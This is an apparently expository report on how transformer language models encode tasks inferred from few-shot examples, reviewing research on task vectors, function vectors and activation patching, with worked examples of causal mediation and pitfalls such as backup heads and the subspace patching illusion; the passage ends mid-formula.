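# Task vectors in transformers: where a language model encodes the task it infers from examples

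## Few-shot prompts, the residual stream and the idea of a task vector

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers take from inside a language model as it processes one prompt. When they insert it while the model processes another prompt, the model performs a particular task. Researchers use task vectors to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Two groups reported such vectors in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the model's whole internal state at one token and one layer, while Todd, Li and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added up the outputs of a few of its components. Researchers still disagree about where in the model the task information sits, how widely it spreads, and what the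 numbers encode.

### The prompt and its parts

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable language model continues with "dirty". The prompt contains neither an instruction to give opposites nor the word "dirty", so the model has to infer the rule from two examples and apply it to a third word.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought this ability to wide attention with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. They typically gave it 10 to 100 examples per prompt and never updated its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. For opposites, recognition seems likelier, since any large body of English contains many antonym pairs.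 The difference matters for task vectors because picking out a task the model has already learned should take much less information than defining a new one.

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word, arrow and comma counts as one token, the prompt has ten:

| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot | input of the first demonstration |
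| 2 | → | separator |
| 3 | cold | label token |
| 4 | , | separator |
| 5 | big | input of the second demonstration |
| 6 | → | separator |
| 7 | small | label token |
| 8 | , | separator |
| 9 | clean | query |
| 10 | → | final token |

A demonstration is one input-output pair, such as "hot → cold". The label tokens are the outputs in the demonstrations. The query is the new input, and the model predicts the answer at the final token.

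Experiments usually compare this prompt with two others. The zero-shot prompt is just "clean →". It doesn't specify a task, so the continuation could be "dirty", "cleaner" or a French translation. (Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for prompts with an instruction but no examples; work on task vectors usually omits the instruction too.) The shuffled-label prompt reassigns the answers among the examples so that they no longer follow the rule, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →".

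### How information moves through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, both describe the computation as a series of additions. The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the vector at every position. The running total at one position is the residual stream. After layer $l$ it is

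$$h_l = h_{l-1} + m_l + \sum_j a_{lj}$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the vector that the previous layer left behind, $a_{lj}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In the standard arrangement the heads act first and the MLP then works on the result.

Expanding the equation layer by layer shows that the vector after the last layer is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers of 16 heads each, this sum has 477 terms: one embedding, 28 MLP outputs and 448 head outputs. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then uses a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Because the multiplication is linear, a researcher who ignores a normalisation step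 can calculate how much each term adds directly to the score for "dirty". Measuring a term's indirect influence, through its effect on later components, requires experiments.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It can transform what is already at the final arrow, but it has no access to the vector at "cold". Moving information between positions is the job of the attention heads. A head at the final arrow scores each of the ten positions, and a softmax converts the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. The head also extracts a value vector $v_i$ from the residual stream at each position. It forms the weighted sum

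$$u = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

and an output matrix projects $u$ into the residual stream as $a_{lj}$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who introduced this way of describing transformers, stress that the choice of positions is separate from the choice of information: one set of matrices determines where a head attends, another determines what it moves. (The attention literature also uses "query" for the vector with which a position scores the others. Here the word always means the new input, "clean".)

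Two constraints follow, and most of the later experiments rely on them. First, the residual stream is the only channel between components, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Any information from "cold" and "small" that affects the answer must therefore reach the final token through attention heads, though it may take several hops, for instance through the comma or the query. Second, heads read only the current and earlier positions, so the vectors at the label tokens cannot depend on the query, which comes after them, and the vector at "cold" contains no information about "big → small".

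### A rule computed once, or a fresh lookup

Hendel and colleagues state the idea of a task vector in the language of learning theory. Ordinary machine learning has two stages. A learning algorithm goes through the training examples and settles on parameters $\theta$, and a function then applies those parameters to new inputs. A linear classifier, for example, computes $\theta \cdot x$, and once it has $\theta$ it can discard the examples. A transformer $T$ receives the demonstrations $S$ and the query $x$ together, so no such division is visible from outside. The hypothesis is that the division exists inside:

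$$T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))$$

Here $A$ is the part of the computation that turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta = A(S)$, and $f$ is the part that produces the answer from $x$ and $\theta$ with no further access to $S$. For the running prompt, $\theta$ would mean something like "give the opposite", and it would be the same whether the query were "clean", "early" or "loud".

The architecture does not guarantee this. Computation at the label tokens cannot depend on the query, because the query comes later in the prompt. But heads at the final arrow can read "clean" and the demonstrations in the same layer and mix them from the start. Heads in every later layer can also read the demonstrations, so $f$ might never stop using $S$. Hendel and colleagues point out that a transformer could in principle run a "non-parametric" method such as nearest neighbour, which keeps all the examples and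 compares each new input with them.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a lookup of roughly this kind in three models of three to four billion parameters. Their prompts attach arbitrary labels to sentences, with "foo" after a description of a pleasant evening and "bar" after a complaint about a restaurant. In the residual stream at each label token, the model stores the label along with the class of the sentence before it. Heads at the last arrow match the class of the new sentence against the stored classes and copy the labels that fit. Their output is therefore a label chosen for this particular query. Copied into a prompt with a different query, it would still encode the old answer, whereas a task vector would encode a rule that the model could apply to the new query.

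The lookup cannot produce "dirty", though, because no label token contains that word, and pretraining cannot teach a model that "foo" will mean a pleasant evening in some future prompt. The two accounts may therefore both be right about different tasks.

For a single head, the contrast has an exact form. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split the sum over positions into the part that comes from the demonstrations and the part that comes from the rest of the prompt:

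$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $b$ is the sum of $\alpha_i v_i$ over the demonstration tokens, $u'$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the other tokens, and $w$ is the share of attention those other tokens receive. The identity holds for any prompt. On the task-vector account, $b$ should barely change between queries, at least in the heads that matter, whereas in a lookup it has to change because the attention weights depend on the query.

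Xiong and colleagues found that $w$ and $b$ are fairly stable across inputs of the same task, which favours the first account. They also report that earlier methods, which insert one fixed vector, recover much of the benefit of demonstrations on simple word tasks but less of it on tasks such as mathematical word problems. Their method does better, even though it also averages $w$ and $b$ over many inputs. Its advantage comes from acting at many layers and positions and from rescaling each head's output. The failures of a single fixed vector are therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations' contribution must vary with every query.

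Todd and colleagues argue that a task vector for opposites also cannot be a simple shift from one word to another. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to the embedding of "big" gave the embedding of "small". Since "big" is also the opposite of "small", adding $v$ again would have to give the embedding of "big". Then $2v = 0$, so $v = 0$, and the two words would have the same embedding. A constant vector can still make a model produce opposites, but only if later layers process it nonlinearly. So $f$ must perform a nontrivial computation, and $\theta$ is closer to a reference to a procedure than to the procedure itself.

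*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) first used the term "task vector" for the vector obtained by subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning on a task from its weights afterward. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term for a vector of activations, the temporary values that a model computes while it processes a prompt. The rest of this report uses the term only in this second sense.

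### Four questions about location

"Where is the task?" can mean at least four things: where a researcher can read the task information, where the model computes it, which components carry it to the final token, and which activations the model's answer depends on. Papers often answer one of these questions but describe the result as if it answered another.

Reading is the easiest to test. A researcher collects activations from prompts for several tasks and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the tasks apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations differ by task, but this does not show that the model uses the difference or that the probe has found the rule. For example, a probe that separates antonyms from translation into French might be detecting French words. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that decodable task information does not show which parts of a concept the model has recovered,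 or whether it has also picked up irrelevant structure.

A probe also doesn't show at which layer or position the model infers the rule. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it, so a probe that succeeds at layer 20 may be reading something that a head wrote at layer 8. The model might compute the relation between "hot" and "cold" at "cold", and heads might later move the result to the final arrow. Or heads might move the separate words to the arrow, and the MLPs there might compute the relation. A probe at the arrow could succeed in both cases. Token order rules out only the positions before position 3, which can't reflect that "hot" goes with "cold".

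Attention heads must carry the information, but a model the size of GPT-J has 448 of them, and several sets of heads may handle successive steps. In the circuit that Gao and Gao describe, about twenty heads in the middle layers move the class of a sentence to its label token, and about ninety heads in the upper layers move labels from there to the last arrow. A search restricted to heads that act at the final token would miss the first set.

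To test whether a model's answer depends on an activation, researchers change the activation and see whether the answer changes. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared this test with reading the task from activations, using Gemma V3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". Once the prompt contained a full example, probes identified the task almost perfectly from the residual stream at all of these formatting tokens, and accuracy stayed high among tasks with a shared vocabulary. The researchers then copied the same activations into the matching positions of zero-shot prompts. Copying the activations at the colon just before the answer restored performance on most tasks, while copying those at the other formatting tokens restored almost none.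 Some of those other activations did partly work when the researchers moved them onto the final colon.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found a similar gap in the 28-layer model Llama-3.2-3B. Their probe identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the last demonstration. But replacing the activation there, or at the first token of the query, with one from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any layer. Hendel and colleagues took their vector from the final token, which is neither of these positions, so the two results do not contradict each other.

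An activation is sufficient for a task if inserting it elsewhere makes the model perform the task there, and necessary if damaging it makes the model answer wrongly. When Cheng and Zhang set the activation at that last demonstration token to zero in a middle layer, accuracy stayed at 100%. The prompt had five demonstrations, and the others can make up for the loss, so a model can normally use an activation without needing it. Adding noise at the first token of the query, by contrast, removed between 53% and 100% of the model's accuracy in the first half of the layers. This drop may have nothing to do with the task, because if the noise destroys the word "clean", the model cannot name its opposite even if it has inferred the rule.

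## How patching experiments locate task information

Researchers usually test whether an answer depends on an activation by activation patching: they replace the activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it down into three runs. For the antonym prompt they would go like this:

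1. In the clean run, the model processes "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and the researcher stores its activations. (The name has nothing to do with the query word.)
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the shuffled-label prompt "hot → small, big → cold, clean →" and the researcher records the probability of "dirty".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the shuffled-label prompt again. When it reaches the chosen component, say one attention head at the final arrow, the researcher swaps in the output stored from the clean run. All later layers then work with the altered value.

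The score is the probability of "dirty" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the patched run for each head shows which heads can restore the answer.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Here both prompts have the same words, format and query, so a head that responds only to the presence of a list of word pairs should give nearly the same output in both runs and score about zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian version locates components that process the language.

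The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters for task vectors. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on queries that it answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Averaged over six tasks, it still got 39.1% right with shuffled labels, but only 5.5% with no demonstrations. Even wrong demonstrations contain information such as the format and the kind of word to produce. An activation that improves accuracy on a zero-shot prompt may be supplying some of that information along with the rule.

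In the running example, the two prompts differ only in their label tokens, at positions 3 and 7. Attention heads cannot read later tokens, so the activations at positions 1 and 2 are identical in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. The final arrow is the same token in both prompts, so any difference in its activations must come through attention heads. Matching positions this way works only when the prompts have the same number of tokens, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, excludes pairs of prompts that differ in length.

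### Total, direct and indirect effects

The arithmetic comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for dividing the effect of a cause among the routes it takes. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The total effect is the change in recovery when patients get the drug. The direct effect is the change when they get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

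Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, applied this analysis to language models, with a neuron or attention head in place of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional increase, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of one component, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave only that component the value it would have had with "man".

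In work on task vectors the cause is the correct pairing of inputs and outputs, and the mediator is usually a head. The indirect effect of head $a$ on the correct answer $y$ is

$$\text{IE}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := a^{*}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

where $a^{*}$ is the head's output under correct demonstrations. "Indirect" here means "by way of this head". It covers both what the head adds directly to the score for "dirty" and what later components do with its output.

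The following numbers are invented. They give the probability of "dirty" in four runs:

| Demonstrations | Head's output taken from | Probability of "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| shuffled | shuffled prompt | 0.10 |
| shuffled | correct prompt | 0.16 |
| correct | shuffled prompt | 0.66 |
| correct | correct prompt | 0.70 |

The total effect is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The head's indirect effect is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06, a tenth of the total. The direct effect, which bypasses the head, is 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56. The indirect and direct effects sum to 0.62, slightly more than the total.

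Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect on this patient, because it does nothing when aspirin is held at zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment cures the disease. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the two effects did roughly add up for the most influential heads in GPT-2, which is a nonlinear model. Nothing guarantees the same for in-context learning, so a researcher can't assume that the indirect effects of 448 heads add up to the total effect.

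### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose that heads A and B both write "give the opposite" into the residual stream at the final arrow, and that the later layers need only one copy. With both heads intact, the model answers "dirty". If a researcher ablates either head alone, meaning that they remove its contribution, the model still answers "dirty" because the other head supplies the same information. If they ablate both, the model no longer gives that answer.

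Each of the two heads is sufficient for the answer and neither is necessary, so ablation and restoration would give different results, both of them correct. Ablating the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters, while restoring them one at a time in the shuffled-label prompt would show that either is enough.

If the later layers need a different piece of information from each head, the results reverse:

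| | Restoring one head in the shuffled-label prompt | Ablating one head in the correct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | brings the answer back | does nothing |
| Both heads are needed | does nothing | destroys the answer |

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two rows to OR and AND gates. They call the first kind of test denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. Heads in a real model will often fall between the rows. The indirect effect on shuffled-label prompts measures a head's sufficiency, so it does not by itself show that the model would fail without that head.

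Finding that a component is sufficient also gives little evidence of where its information originates. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is sufficient because its stored value already contains the result of the earlier computation.

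### Why a layer and a few heads can both carry the task

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a researcher copies the whole residual stream. At each position, the state after layer $l$ is the running sum of the embedding $h_0$ and all the head and MLP outputs so far:

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\Big(m_k + \sum_j a_{kj}\Big)$$

After 12 layers of GPT-J, this sum has 205 terms. One is the embedding of the final token, an arrow, which is the same for every task. The difference between the state for antonyms and the state for French translation therefore comes from the other 204 terms.

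Todd and colleagues build a function vector for GPT-J from only ten attention heads, while Hendel and colleagues copy the entire hidden state at one layer. If the ten heads write task information to the final arrow, their outputs are part of the state in every layer after they act, so copying the state copies them too. The claims that the task is in the hidden state of layer 12 and that ten heads carry it can therefore describe the same activations. The match is not exact, because a function vector can include heads from layers after the one whose state a researcher copies.

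The equation does not determine how few heads are enough, since the state would be an equally good task vector if 150 heads each contributed a little. Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 had as much effect on gender bias as intervening on all of them, but other behaviours may be spread across more heads. The count also depends on how much of the effect a researcher wants to recover. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

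It is also unclear what the MLPs add. Todd and colleagues searched only among attention heads because heads are the components that move information between positions. But an MLP at the final arrow could combine the outputs of several heads into a more usable form. The result would be in the hidden state but missing from any sum of head outputs.

The sum covers only one token position, so the role of the other positions is also disputed. In a normal prompt, attention heads in later layers can retrieve more task information from the demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, so a vector that works there is sufficient without them. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the vector when demonstrations are available.

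### Choices that change the result

A researcher can insert a vector by overwriting the old activation or by adding to it. Overwriting the state at the final arrow deletes whatever the model had already gathered there about the query. Adding keeps that information but duplicates whatever the two states have in common. Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's hidden state over many prompts for a task and added the average to the state of a zero-shot prompt. Over six tasks, this raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%, while adding a function vector raised it to 57.5%. When the prompt contained examples with shuffled labels, the gap was much smaller, with 79.5% for the averaged state and 90.8% for the function vector. Hendel and colleagues replaced the state instead of adding to it, so the 9.5% result does not test their method or show that the hidden state carries the task poorly.

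A patching experiment can use an activation from a single prompt or an average over many prompts. If a head's output has one part that depends on the task and another that depends on the query, averaging over many queries keeps the first and blurs the second. So if the averaged vector works, the information that is constant across queries must be enough. It may fail because the needed information varied from query to query and was lost in the average. An activation from a single prompt keeps both parts, so it can carry over traces of its own query or answer.

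For ablation, the simplest replacement value is zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A head may give roughly the same output on all text, and later layers may depend on that output, so zeroing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which keeps the constant part and removes the variation. The choice of prompts to average over matters because the mean over antonym prompts alone would still contain the antonym task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, average each head's output over a dataset of many tasks and report that their findings also hold under other kinds of ablation.

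Patching several places at once can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL as the model recalled facts. When they restored windows of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. They recommend starting with single layers, because a window can make a weak peak look pronounced.

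Patching a single token position can miss task information that the model keeps in several copies. Cheng and Zhang found that patches at single positions never made the model switch tasks. They also replaced the layer 8 activations at the output tokens of all five demonstrations together. In prompts that asked the model to repeat a word, these patches, taken from an uppercase task, made it write the word in capitals 94% of the time. This was one of their best results, and the average success rate across 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%.

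The measured effect of a head also depends on the score used. The invented head raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.10 to 0.16. If another word is still the most probable, accuracy does not change. The probability rises by 0.06, and its natural logarithm rises by 0.47. If the head instead raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.0016, the logarithm would rise by the same amount, but the probability would rise by only 0.0006. Todd and colleagues rank heads by their average gain in probability, which therefore gives most weight to prompts on which "dirty" was already fairly likely.

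Measuring probability can also hide heads that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". In their corrupted prompts, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and their probability-based search missed a head that earlier work had shown to be harmful. They prefer the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. This works well when there are two names to compare, but for a prompt like "clean →" it is less obvious which wrong word's score to subtract.

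Yin and Steinhardt found that the attention heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy differ from those that matter most for another common measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

### Compensation and unnatural activations

Unlike the two redundant heads above, which were both active all along, backup heads do little until another head fails. In the task with John and Mary, when researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, a backup head starts to copy it. The ablated head then looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this compensation is usually incomplete, citing a measurement in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect and left 30% visible. Researchers can also ablate heads in groups. Yin and Steinhardt remove between 1% and 20% of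 a model's heads at a time, which makes compensation less likely if the group includes the backups.

Results for groups of heads can be hard to interpret because a head can belong to two groups. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ran their tests without the overlap. When they ablated the heads that scored highest on one measure, they spared any in the top 2% on the other.

A patched or ablated model may also end up in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences about John and Mary in two ways, by swapping one name for another and by adding random noise to the name's embedding. On intact sentences, the heads that copy the answer give the correct name 58% of their attention. After the swap, they follow the same pattern with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention,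 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored a set of earlier heads that steer the copying. This recovered the full logit difference in the swapped sentences, but only about half of it in the noisy ones. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was meant to remove, and they recommend swapping tokens wherever possible.

Shuffling labels is a kind of swap, so it is less likely to give the model unnatural activations. Inserting a task vector into a zero-shot prompt is less natural, because the final token then holds traces of ten demonstrations that aren't in the prompt. A success is still good evidence, since an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to produce "dirty" for "clean" and "late" for "early", but a failure is hard to interpret. In ablation, a drop in accuracy is the ambiguous result, because the unnatural value may have caused it. Cheng and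 Zhang found that accuracy survived overwriting with zeros, which is harder to attribute to the unnatural value.

### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation. They choose a unit vector $v$, change the activation $h$ along $v$ to match its value $h'$ from the other run, and leave the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

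Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit varies with $x$ but has an output weight of zero, and the second has a nonzero output weight but is always zero.

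Patching from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly, even though it leaves the unit that carries the signal unchanged. It uses the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence, such as John and Mary. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to make the model choose the wrong name, and patching that direction cut the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP layer, which includes that direction, did not cut it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after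 replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same removal test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful, and it also failed. Removing the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero leaves only a fifth of the effect, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patch flipped at most 4.2% of the model's predictions, while in their own work such patches often have the intended result about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component needn't flip predictions to matter, since several usually share a signal.

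The objection to the test is a good one, and a shrinking effect does not by itself prove an illusion. But the null result for the entire MLP layer doesn't depend on that test, so a successful patch along one direction is still poor evidence that the layer normally passes on the information.

Task vectors are less prone to this problem than most subspace patches. Copying a whole hidden state replaces the entire old activation at that position, so the patch cannot mix parts of two states. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the residual stream at the last token is safer to patch than an MLP, because everything the model computes at that position has to pass through the residual stream. A direction they trained there had about the same effect with and without the part that does not affect the name-copying heads. Adding a vector is riskier than copying a state, because the old state remains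 and the sum may be a state the model never produces on its own. Vectors trained by gradient descent to produce the right answers need the most caution, because training will use any pathway that works, dormant or not.

### Reading a task without using it

The small network also shows that locating information by probe can pick out a unit the output does not use. Its first hidden unit always equals $x$, so a probe on it would read the input perfectly, even though the unit's weight in the output is zero.

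Real models can also hold information that a probe can read but that has no effect on the output. Each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values therefore have no effect on the rest of the model, yet a probe can read them as easily as the others. Makelov and colleagues examined the residual stream itself after GPT-2's eighth layer and found no direction that leaves all the later components unaffected. But information in the residual stream can still have no effect because of its position. After the last layer's attention heads have acted, nothing at the token "small" can reach the final arrow, where the model predicts the answer. A probe at "small" might still identify the antonym task, even though that copy of the task information can no longer affect the answer.

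Vig and colleagues give two further reasons for caution about probes. A representation may contain a property the model doesn't use, either by coincidence or because the property shares a cause with something the model does use. It is also hard to separate what the model has computed from what the probe learned during its own training. For example, given the vectors for "hot" and "cold", a sufficiently powerful probe could learn on its own that they are opposites.

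If patching an activation changes the model's answer in the predicted way, this shows that the model uses the task information in that activation. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not use that information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. To find out which, the researcher has to patch the likely copies at the same time.

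## The layer-level account: one hidden state carries the task

Hendel and colleagues tested the equation $T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))$ by assigning $A$ and $f$ to different layers of the model. They proposed that the first $L$ layers at the final arrow build $\theta$ from the demonstrations, and the remaining layers apply it to the query. The task vector is then the hidden state at the arrow after layer $L$, and it should still work in a prompt without demonstrations.

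### The dummy-query procedure

In an ordinary run, $\theta$ may depend on the query, and $f$ may go on reading the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues closed both routes:

1. They ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, for example "hot → cold, big → small, loud →", and stored the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
2. They ran the model on the real query alone, "clean →".
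3. When the second run reached layer $L$, they overwrote the state at the arrow with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

Step 3 overwrites everything the second run had computed at the arrow, so the token there could be anything. The later layers have to get "clean" from its own position, which the patch doesn't change.

Blocking attention to the query instead of using the dummy led to poor performance. The dummy makes $\theta$ independent of the real query, though $\theta$ may still hold traces of "loud" or even of its opposite, "quiet".

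### Accuracy with and without demonstrations

The test covered 18 tasks: six on letters and lists (such as giving the next letter or the last item), four on translation, four on grammar and vocabulary (including antonyms), and four on facts (such as capital cities). Every answer was a single token. The seven models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ for each model using separate development data.

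With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. They got 10–20% right with the bare query. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy averaged across tasks was 15% with the bare query, 79% with the vector and 87% with demonstrations.

The averages hide a wide spread:

| Task | Model | Bare query | With vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | LLaMA 13B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
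| Next letter | GPT-J | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| To lowercase | GPT-J | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| English to Spanish | Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| First item of a list | LLaMA 30B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

GPT-J did better on "next letter" with the vector than with the demonstrations used to produce it. On "to lowercase", GPT-J lost more than half its accuracy with the vector, but all three Pythia models scored 100%, so the task alone can't explain GPT-J's drop. The last row provides almost no evidence, because LLaMA 30B already gives the first item of a list without demonstrations or the vector.

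A high bare-query score also inflates the share of accuracy that a vector seems to retain. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested the method on eight text-classification datasets. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5% on bare queries, 70.8% with the vector and 82.7% with 30 demonstrations. The vector thus kept 86% of the few-shot accuracy, in line with the original result, but closed only 38% of the gap between the bare-query and few-shot scores. For LLaMA 13B on the 18 tasks, it closed about 90% of that gap. Part of the difference may arise because Kwon and colleagues let the model choose only among each task's labels, so a vector could gain little just by indicating what kind of word to produce.

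The vector can also work better than the demonstrations when the new query is very different from the old ones. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took vectors from text examples such as "Greece : Athens" and inserted them into prompts whose query was an image. With these vectors, Idefics2, a model that processes text and images, answered 51% of queries correctly over six tasks, compared with 18% when the same text examples were in the prompt and 1% with no examples. This result suggests that the vectors do not depend heavily on their original queries.

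### Why the middle layers work best

Hendel and colleagues repeated the procedure for each choice of $L$. Accuracy peaked at a similar middle layer in every model, even though the LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) found the peak at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, on a sample of 1,000 varied tasks.

Patching fails in very early layers because the state at the arrow has not yet taken in the task. Before the first layer, it is only the arrow's embedding, so the patch replaces it with an identical copy. The state becomes useful as heads bring in information from the demonstrations. Patching can also fail in late layers, because the heads that carry the query to the arrow may already have acted, in which case "clean" never reaches it. The stored state also increasingly contains the answer to the dummy query. The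 best layer is therefore late enough for the task information to have arrived and early enough for the model still to read a new query.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, observed all three stages in a related experiment. Their prompts contained a short story and a question about it, and they patched the state at the final token from one prompt into another. For example, the first prompt might ask for the city in one story, and the second for the main character in a different story. In Pythia 2.8B, after patches before layer 13, the model still named the second story's character. After patches at layers 15 and 16, it named the second story's city, with its normal accuracy. After patches beyond layer 27, it named the first story's city. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the answer to the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story reached at least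 70% of the normal probability. Because a question sets the task here, this experiment parallels the one with demonstrations but does not replicate it.

Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence when they converted the state at the last colon into words, layer by layer. With examples of countries and capitals, roughly the first half of the layers gave a token associated with the colon. The next 40% gave words such as "headquarters", and the last 10% gave names of cities. Vectors from the middle of the model worked best.

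Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured how well the states at the final token separate the tasks. For each pair of tasks $t$ and $t'$ they computed

$$\frac{\text{var}_t + \text{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

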